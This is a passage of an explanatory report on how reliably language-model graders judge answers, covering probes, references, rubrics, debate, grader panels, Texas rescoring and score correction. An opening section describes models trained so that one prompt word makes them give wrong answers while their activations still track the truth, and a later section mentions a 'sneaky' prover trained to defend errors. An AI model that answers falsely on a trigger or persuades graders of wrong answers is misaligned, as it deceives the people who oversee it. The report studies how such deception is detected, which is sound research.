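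The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between two reference scores the probes recovered, where the lower score came from probes trained to predict Bob's wrong answers and the higher from probes trained on the truth. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The reference scores were then AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, and the best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap, scoring a little under 0.8. It recovered 86% on questions about whether one sentence implies another, but only 40% on a set of science questions.

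Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the right answer whatever the model's output, while those on later layers often followed Bob's mistakes. Burns and colleagues' label-free method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, so its main advantage, that it can learn from questions nobody can label, didn't help in this test. In an early version of the study, which covered only addition, every kind of probe did much worse when the prompts mixed 13 different wordings.

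These models learned both the right answers and Bob's mistakes in the same training, and a single word in the prompt determined which they gave. This differs from a model that simply has a fact wrong. The results show that a model can give a wrong answer while still containing a usable sign of the right one, but not how often this happens in models that weren't deliberately trained to do it.

### True, or what people believe

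Mallen and colleagues' test distinguishes what is true from what the model outputs, but not from what well-informed people believe, because the truth and informed opinion agreed on every question with a correct label. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge the same limit when they describe a correct answer as one that is accepted "according to humans".

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and representing what a given writer would believe helps them do this. A probe trained on labelled facts could therefore be detecting what is true, what an expert would say, what most people would say, or which statements are common in print. All four give the same result for "Paris is in France", so more examples like it can't show which one the probe detects.

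Common misconceptions can help distinguish a probe that tracks popular belief from one that tracks the truth or expert opinion. For example, many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, but astronomers know that it doesn't. A probe that accepts this explanation is tracking popular belief. This test is enough for ordinary grading, since a teacher wants the answer an astronomer would accept. It is harder to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or expert opinion, because that requires questions on which the experts are wrong and the researchers know better. The difference would matter most if people used a grader on questions no expert can answer.

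### Do probes carry over to new questions?

A probe that works only on the kind of question it was trained on is little better than an ordinary classifier. Burns and colleagues found that their probes also worked well on other kinds of question. One trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other sets of questions, about the same as probes trained and tested on a single set. More recent results are less encouraging.

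*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several tasks and found that the probes generally failed on the other tasks. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and two probes that detect the same thing should have similar directions. The study compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and probes worked on one another's tasks only when their directions were close. The paper calls the pairs below 0.5 nearly orthogonal. That description is loose, since 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, but the probes are still far from sharing a single direction for truth.

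To find where probes fail, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built statements of increasing difficulty and trained probes on every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. By layer 4, a probe could almost perfectly separate true from false statements of the simplest kind, such as "The city of Paris is in France". On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, where guessing would give 0.5. They consistently scored true statements lower than false ones, apparently because they had learned whether a city and a country go together and ignored the "not". Probes on the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

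Correctness was harder to detect in statements that required counting or calculation. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and equations with up to three operations. A sign of correctness appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts performed poorly on these statements. The model knew the necessary facts about each city, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the failure. The researchers conclude that probes are reliable mainly when the model can recall the answer, and fail when it has to work out and store intermediate results. Most of the errors that graders miss, such as an omitted case in a proof, also require intermediate results to detect.

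Changing the prompt or the training data can make probes more general. Poulis and colleagues found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the probes' directions and could help the probes carry over between factual tasks. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes carried over better after training on more than 40 varied datasets. Varied training data also helped Kadavath and colleagues' classifiers.

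### Probes on graders

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied probes to language-model graders. They had 50 open models choose the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second. They then trained a probe for each model to predict the human choice. The table shows average results on five of the eight benchmarks. The "length alone" column shows how well answer length predicts the human choice, where 50% is chance.

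| Benchmark | Length alone | Model's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer is designed to look better, and the models' verdicts were less accurate than chance. Probes trained on the models' activations reached 84.6% accuracy, but always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations contained some information about which answer was better that the verdicts did not reflect, but much less than it appeared before this correction.

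The probes helped most where surface features predicted the human choice. They gave no advantage on two other tasks in which the model scored one answer at a time against a rubric. JudgeBench is closest to the problem of plausible wrong answers because each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question. On JudgeBench, the models' verdicts were barely better than chance, and the probes added almost nothing.

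Two other studies help explain how a grader's verdict can differ from its activations. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that a small set of components in the middle and later layers computes much of the judgment, but that reliability also depends on how the result passes from those components to the output. A grader's verdict can therefore change with the output format specified in the prompt. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained probes on four graders to predict whether a verdict would change if the two answers swapped places. Probes trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without further training. The probes predict whether a verdict is unstable, which is easier than predicting which answer is correct.

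### What a probe could add to grading

The most realistic use of a probe is as a second opinion. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's output, as long as the two make different mistakes. A grader could send an answer to a person whenever its verdict differs from the probe's, much as Texas does when its scoring engine has low confidence in a score. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual patterns of activations, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. It separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector needs no examples of wrong answers, but an unusual pattern doesn't always mean there is an error.

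None of this supplies knowledge that the model lacks. If a model picked up in training the false explanation that summer is warm because Earth's tilt brings a hemisphere closer to the Sun, its activations will presumably mark that explanation as true, and the probe will repeat the error.

Burns and colleagues add a second condition, that the model must be evaluating whether the text is true while it processes it. A quick reading may not be enough for that. Since gpt-oss-120b found some errors in proofs only by reasoning at length, a probe on its activations after a quick reading might not have detected them.

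## Do rubrics, tools, critiques or extra graders make the verdict more reliable?

A probe cannot correct what a model has learned wrongly, so a grader sometimes needs outside information, which can come from a reference answer, a search or a critic. A rubric specifies what the grader should look for, and a panel of graders averages out mistakes that only one of them makes.

### What a reference answer adds

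Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested language-model graders in three languages with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Without one, the graders tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding one reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case, but usually fewer. A comparison with human marks on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements.

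*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares a reference with background knowledge on 500 test pairs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Added to the prompt | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | 0.29 |
| Background knowledge | 0.852 | 0.70 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 0.84 |
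| Both | 0.903 | 0.81 |

Background knowledge closed most of the gap, but the grader did slightly better with the reference alone than with both. Part of the reference's advantage is an artefact of this test, in which the correct answers repeated the reference. The grader wrongly rejected only 4.4% of the correct answers, which implies that it accepted about 12% of the wrong answers. It would probably have rejected more correct answers if people had written them in their own words.

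The same paper found that references did not help with grading summaries. When the prompt included a reference summary, the grader flagged more error-free sentences as errors. The increase was statistically significant under a strict scoring rule but not under a generous one, so the evidence is weak. But it fits the paper's conclusion that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. Short factual questions usually have only one acceptable answer. Goloburda and colleagues found 98.0% agreement between their grader and a human annotator on questions with one answer, and 99.3% on questions with several.

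A reference answer helps most when the grader could not have answered the question itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that graders without a reference agreed well with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves, and that human-written references largely fixed this. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly still graded other answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

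However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that graders become unreliable when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. This is a problem for questions that involve common misconceptions. A model that learned that Earth's changing distance from the sun causes the seasons may override a correct reference that a model with no learned explanation might follow.

Many tasks have no reference answer, so developers often ask a model for an overall rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as raters on answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run, so they were of little use for telling good answers from better ones.

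### Splitting the judgement into criteria

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. Suppose an answer must meet three criteria, and the grader judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A correct answer then passes all three checks 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A wrong answer that fails one criterion passes only 4.5% of the time, because the grader must misjudge that criterion and judge the other two correctly. Requiring every criterion lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

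The benefit depends on how accurately a grader checks a single criterion. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions such as a required format, topic or tone. Four graders first judged each answer against its whole list of criteria at once, all of which people had written or checked. The study discarded the criteria on which all four agreed, and the same graders judged the rest one at a time. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easy set. Otherwise, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four graders' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the criterion went into the hard set of 1,452 items, labelled with their verdict.

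Pan and colleagues tested 18 graders in all, 12 of them on the hard set. These are six of the twelve:

| Grader | Balanced accuracy, hard set | J |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 0.11 |

The last two did little better than guessing. On the easy set, GPT-4o reached 84.4%. The hard set exaggerates how often graders fail in ordinary use because it contains only criteria on which four graders had twice disagreed. The top score is also suspect because o3 helped set the labels. Two people who labelled a sample of 160 items from both sets agreed with the official labels on 85%, so even a grader that always agreed with these two people would have scored well below 100% on those items. The test measures whether an answer follows instructions, not whether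 it is true.

Pan and colleagues' advice on procedure is more certain because it comes from comparing each grader with itself under different procedures. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. Giving reasons before the verdict added about seven points for GPT-4.1 and eight or nine for a smaller Qwen model. The procedure also affects published scores. When three graders marked the same answers from one model on another benchmark, their scores ranged from 55% to 80% if they judged whole lists without reasons, and from 62% to 74% if they judged single criteria with reasons.

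Partial credit makes rubric grading less reliable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared automated graders with human markers on long research reports. With a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 out of 1. Allowing a "partly met" verdict lowered it by about 0.20. Some drop is expected, because random guessing scores 0.5 with two balanced labels and about 0.33 with three, but that doesn't explain all of it.

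A rubric doesn't remove leniency either. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a student chatbot's answers on the same scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 also had three graded examples and the documents the chatbot had used. It almost matched the raters' average on whether the answers stuck to those documents (1.67 against 1.63), which it could judge by comparing two texts. On correctness, it averaged 1.44 against the raters' 1.24, and its agreement with them on individual answers was slight (kappa 0.14).

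### A perfect check of a bad rubric

A grader can check every criterion correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the rubric doesn't anticipate the answer. For example, the third criterion in the earlier rubric for the seasons question is that the answer must not attribute the seasons to Earth's distance from the Sun. Suppose a pupil writes that the tilt brings the northern hemisphere closer to the Sun in June, so the days are longer and hotter. This answer meets the first two criteria because it names the tilt and links it to the length of the day. A grader that reads the third criterion literally will pass the answer on that too, because it blames the hemisphere's distance from the Sun rather than Earth's. The pupil then gets full marks for a misconception.

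Better graders do not solve this problem, as the training experiments with a strong grader and an incomplete rubric showed. High agreement between graders, or between runs of the same grader, doesn't rule it out either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) had three leading models judge the same 1,306 criteria for answers about software, and each pair agreed closely, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.84. The paper attributes this agreement to criteria that each make a single, self-contained point. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Three graders that apply the seasons rubric literally would agree just as closely, and all three would pass the pupil.

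*Rubricon* therefore measures separately how well graders apply criteria that experts wrote and how good its own automatically written rubrics are. *RubricCraft* (2026), which writes rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, takes the position that a rubric's scores cannot show whether the rubric is good. It tests whether a rubric separates better solutions from worse ones and gives the same verdict when the grading is repeated. It also compares the rubric with a hastily written one and with a program that checks each cell against a finished workbook. No such program exists for a question like the one about the seasons, so someone has to collect wrong answers and test whether the rubric catches them.

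### Looking things up

A grader with access to a search engine can check facts that are missing from both the reference and its own training. But the answer it is grading can influence the search. For example, a search for "northern hemisphere closer to the Sun in June" will turn up pages that repeat the misconception. Feng and colleagues avoid this by searching with the question alone. A model writes up to three queries for Wikipedia and condenses the results into a short note with sources. The grader then records on a fixed form whether the answer matches a reference and, if not, whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. If the note does neither, the grader uses its own knowledge. A program converts the form into a score from 0 to 1.

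The test used fresh answers to trivia questions, limited to the 384 that people had labelled correct or wrong. The table gives the average credit that wrong answers received and that correct answers lost, so lower is better in every column.

| Grader | Credit to wrong answers | Credit lost by correct answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
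| Form without the note | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| Form with the note | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Most of the improvement came from the form, which lets the grader accept a correct answer that the references omit. The search added a smaller gain. Both also led the grader to give wrong answers more credit, almost three times as much with the note as under the strict comparison. The trade-off is worthwhile for marking a quiz, but it may not be for rewarding a model during training, where false acceptances do more harm.

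The advantage also depended on the grader model. The table shows results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but with GPT-6.1 Terra the new method's average error was no lower than that of the competing methods. Feng and colleagues also warn that a loosely worded note can support a wrong answer, and that a falsehood planted on a web page would end up in the note.

### What a formal proof certifies

Lean, the proof checker that *LeanPRM* used for its labels, is a much stronger tool for mathematics. It rejects any proof with a missing case or an unjustified claim, but its verdict applies only to the formal version of a question, which may not match the question asked.

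Errors in translating a question into a formal statement can make wrong answers provable or true claims false. If the formal version contains contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, so any answer can be proved. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5. The claim that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing is therefore false when translated this way, and a model would fail to prove it because of the translation.

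Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by a mechanical proof. The faults included trivially true statements, which inflate a model's score, and statements that nobody could prove, which lower it. The survey also describes a program that translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, even though a proof checker had approved each proof.

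Running a program against tests has the same limitation, because tests check only the cases their author thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, for 28.5% of the sampled software tasks, repeated attempts produced a wrong fix that passed the tests.

### Critics and debaters

A second model can also help by pointing out what is wrong with an answer. If a pupil attributes the seasons to each hemisphere's distance from the Sun, the second model might respond that the Earth's tilt hardly changes that distance. A grader that would not have produced this objection can still check it.

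In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debates did help, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists some differences between the two experiments, including that the 2023 judges could not read the story at all and could question the debaters.

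Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. The debaters write their arguments simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds, and the judge receives the full transcript. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that is right half the time. But a debater can help simply by quoting a passage the judge can't see, and debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

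A grader usually sees the question and the whole answer, so experiments that hide no text from the judge are more comparable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included such tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and debate beat consultancy by less on these than on tasks with hidden text. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate.

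*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, with nothing hidden from it. The table gives the gain over judging without a critic, in points out of 100, on a score that averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution for itself.

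| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

For the first three pairs, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false rejection rate hardly changed. A critic is therefore most useful for reducing false acceptances, the error that remains with other aids. One short critique was enough, since letting the two models answer each other made no measurable difference. The size of the gain depended on the prompt, and with simpler instructions it was 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair.

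In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both problems appeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

A critic therefore has to be better than the grader at finding errors, and measuring that requires answers whose errors experts have already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides such datasets for science, mathematics and medicine. Experts validated the errors, some of which models had made without being asked to. By early 2025, leading models already matched or beat the paper's cautious estimates of expert performance on most of them. The datasets remain useful for testing weaker graders, but strong results on them are poor evidence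 of performance on harder material, such as the university-level proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, where leading models of 2026 still missed many errors. The scores also contain some grading error, because another model decided whether each error a critic named matched the experts' note.

### When persuasion makes the verdict worse

Arguments can also mislead a judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a solver that defended its answer unopposed made judges more likely to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The critic helped mainly by undoing this effect.

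Hearing both sides argue does not always make a judge more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% as a judge, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. If debate had no effect, a change as large as Claude's would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.2's about 4% of the time. Neither result is strong evidence alone, and the evidence for the decline is nearly as strong as the evidence for the improvement. People gained the most but still ended far below where both models started.

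Critics can invent faults, and a confident objection to a correct answer may turn a right verdict into a wrong one. This did not happen much in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where most of the critics' errors were failures to object, but nobody had trained those critics to win. Training a debater to win could teach it to defend errors well, as it taught the sneaky model in the prover-verifier games.

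### Why nine graders can be worth two

The simplest way to use more than one grader is to let them vote. Lelièvre and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash for their benchmark so that no single model's bias would decide the verdict. A vote removes one grader's error only if the other graders don't make the same error.

Suppose three graders each accept 20 out of 100 wrong explanations of the seasons. If their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will accept about 10, half as many as one grader. Now suppose that 15 of the explanations are the convincing "closer hemisphere" kind and fool all three graders, and that each grader also accepts five of the other 85 at random. The majority vote will then accept about 16, because it removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the 15 that the graders share.

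The waste can be expressed as a number of effective votes. Take the correlation between the graders' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the graders always fail on the same answers. For *k* graders with an average correlation of *r*, the formula is

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the example, *r* is about 0.7, so three graders are worth 3 ÷ 2.4, or about 1.2 votes.

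Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, five graders would provide almost two effective votes, and a thousand would provide no more than 2.6.

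The panel of nine models got 72.0% right and the best single model got 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine graders with these error rates but no shared mistakes would have got about 94% right. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had different makers. Asking the models to reason first raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

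This was not a test of grading free-text answers, and the people themselves disagreed about many of the sentences. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of rubric grading, supports the same conclusion. It examined 92 mistakes that a different type of grading system had made on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics. Three language models repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. The three models' median verdict did not beat the best single grader on any of the study's test sets, and on one set of essays it was 12.8 points worse.

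### The case for panels

Comparing a panel with the best single grader is unfair, because people must mark the answers before anyone knows which grader is best. The nine models in Kohli's main test averaged about 67.5%, so the panel beat a model picked at random by more than four points on average. Kohli uses this comparison to reconcile the result with a 2024 study by Pat Verga and colleagues, in which panels of small models did better than one large grader. Giving graders a reference may also help. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, agreement with people rose to a kappa of 0.79 when three graders with a reference voted together.

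Giving some graders' votes more weight can recover a little more accuracy. CARE, which Jitian Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, estimates how much graders share the same biases and adjusts for this when combining their scores. It cut the error of the combined score by up to 25%. Kohli's attempts were less successful. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that also used the correlations between models recovered a fifth of the missing accuracy on one set of questions but did worse than an unweighted vote on another.

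Disagreement among a panel of graders may be more useful than their majority vote. Pan and colleagues had people label a set of 506 difficult criteria. When four graders all agreed on a criterion, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they were split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while the best single grader was right 79.9% of the time. A school could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a teacher, much as Texas does with low-confidence scores. But the teacher would never see the answers that every grader gets wrong in the same way. In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs of sentences, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

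## How can one tell whether a grader is good enough?

Developers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of human markers. This test is only as reliable as the markers, and it is useful only if the test answers resemble the ones the grader will face later.

### Agreement with markers who disagree

Texas accepts its scoring engine if the engine agrees with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. A grader can pass that test and still make many mistakes. Suppose two teachers each judge 90% of answers correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of answers, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A perfect grader would agree with either teacher on 90%. A grader that had learned to copy one teacher's judgments, including the mistakes, could agree with that teacher on nearly every answer and still misjudge one in ten.

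How often markers disagree depends on what they are marking. The two researchers who marked the Korean fire-safety answers agreed closely. Chae and colleagues explain that the markers could be reliable without legal expertise because they had the official reply and the relevant law. British psychology essays have no such answer key, and the correlation between two markers' scores can fall below 0.5.

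A grader that does well on one kind of answer may not do well on another, even within law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. On the written judgments, a language-model grader's marks differed substantially from those given by experienced members of the chamber and judges.

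Agreement among graders is even weaker evidence. Lelièvre and colleagues report that the three language models that marked the English and Kiswahili benchmark agreed with one another on 92.8% to 98.7% of short answers. But all three worked from the same list of accepted answers, so they could all reject a valid synonym missing from it and still agree.

Lelièvre and colleagues also checked whether graders favoured answers written by models from their own company. They counted how often each grader accepted an answer that the other two rejected, and found no meaningful difference between the counts for answers from the grader's own company and for other answers. The check needs no human marks, but it can't detect a mistake that all three graders make.

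### The Texas rescoring of 2026

Texas school districts can ask the state to have a person rescore a test, whether a computer or a person scored it first. In spring 2026 they sent in 64,489 reading tests, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024. The reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores and people the other 42%, according to state figures that KSAT published.

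People originally score only about a quarter of the written answers, but 42% of the corrections are to scores they gave. This doesn't show that people make more mistakes than the engine, because the engine passes them its low-confidence and unusual answers, which are harder to mark. The published figures also leave out how many of the resubmitted tests each had scored, which is needed to work out an error rate.

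The districts chose which tests to send for rescoring, so the results varied with their choices. A district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change and nothing if it does, and higher scores can improve a school's official rating, so districts had reason to choose carefully. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district reports that scores changed on 29% of its 452 tests from grades 3 to 8, but on only 8% of its 145 high-school English tests. Northside used its own statistical model to pick 60 tests from one school, and three of them reached a higher performance level. North East looked at its pupils' scores and sent none.

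The growth in rescoring requests is also weak evidence that the scoring got worse. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes it to greater awareness among superintendents. The state also took over part of the cost in December 2025, when the Texas Education Agency began automatically rescoring long written answers on reading tests that fall within one point of the next performance level. Some districts told the Texas Tribune that this left them money to submit more tests, and one submitted tests from pupils who were two points short.

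Even if the rescored tests were chosen fairly, the share of scores raised would not be an error rate, because a rescore cannot lower a score. If a second marker scored 20% of tests higher and 20% lower, one in five rescored tests would go up, even though the first markers were no harsher than the second. The real figure of about one in five reflects such chance differences, genuine mistakes and the districts' skill in finding those mistakes.

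The state can cite a much smaller figure, since fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading exams had their scores changed. But that figure leaves out wrong scores that nobody rechecked and scores that were too high. Rescoring a random sample of tests would give a better estimate than either figure, provided the rescorers did not know the first score and could raise or lower it.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

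The formula for a model's average reward during training also gives the share of answers a grader accepts. It is the false acceptance rate plus J times the true accuracy. Rearranging it gives

true accuracy = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

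The fire-safety grader accepted 62.1% of answers, with a false acceptance rate of 3.2% and a J of 0.818. The correction gives (0.621 − 0.032) ÷ 0.818, or 72%, which is the share that people marked correct. This match is guaranteed because the two error rates were calculated from those same answers.

The correction is useful when nobody has marked the answers. The same grader accepted 47.3% of the answers from Exaone3.5-7.8B, a smaller Korean model that had the relevant law in its prompt. The formula corrects this to about 54%. That estimate is right only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on Exaone's answers as on GPT-4o's, which Chae and colleagues did not test.

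An uncorrected score is too high when the true accuracy is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. The turning point is the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. For the fire-safety grader it is about 18%, so the grader understates the accuracy of almost any competent model. Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its turning point is 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of every model below that.

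### How many human marks does a correction need?

The error rates are estimated from a sample that people have marked, so the corrected score is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval that uses the number of answers the grader judged and the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people marked. The formula divides the whole margin by J, so a grader with half the J needs about four times as many marks to give an equally precise score.

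Lee and colleagues' example grader has a J of 0.6. If it accepts 60% of a new model's answers, the correction turns that into 50%. If people have marked 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the interval around the corrected score would run from about 41% to 59%, even if the grader judged an unlimited number of answers. The paper mentions a case in which about 200 human-marked answers bring the interval's width under 10 points, but the corrected score there is 0%, so the lower half of the interval is cut off.

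A researcher could instead use all 200 human marks on the new model's answers and ignore the grader. That would give a narrower interval, from about 43% to 57%. Lee and colleagues worked out that, if the grader's two error rates are equal, using it helps only when J is above about 0.71 and the model's true accuracy is not too close to 0% or 100%.

The fire-safety grader passes this test. By the same formula, using it would take about three-quarters as many human marks as direct marking to reach the same precision. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

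### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of correct answers changes. It fails if the grader's error rates change, as they do when a stronger model writes the answers. Zhou and colleagues' grader caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a strong one. If it accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, and each model is right half the time, it will accept 61% of the weak model's answers (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.32) and 86.5% of the strong model's (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.83). The strong model would appear to lead by more than 25 points, although the two are equally accurate.

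Correcting the strong model's score with the weak model's error rates makes it less accurate. The corrected score is (0.865 − 0.32) ÷ 0.58, or 94%, when the true score is 50%. The strong model's own error rates do give 50%, but J is then only 0.07, so small mistakes in measuring the rates have large effects. If the false acceptance rate were 80% in the human-marked sample but really 83%, the corrected score would be 65%.

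This happens with real graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, and the table gives each method's estimate of that lead.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
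|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models more than doubled the mistake, and the interval did not reflect this. Separate rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of people's marks on a sample of each model's answers. It adjusts that average by a fraction of the difference between the grader's acceptance rate on all the answers and its rate on the sample. The fraction is smaller for worse graders, so they do less damage. Here, PPI++ picked the right winner but exaggerated the lead.

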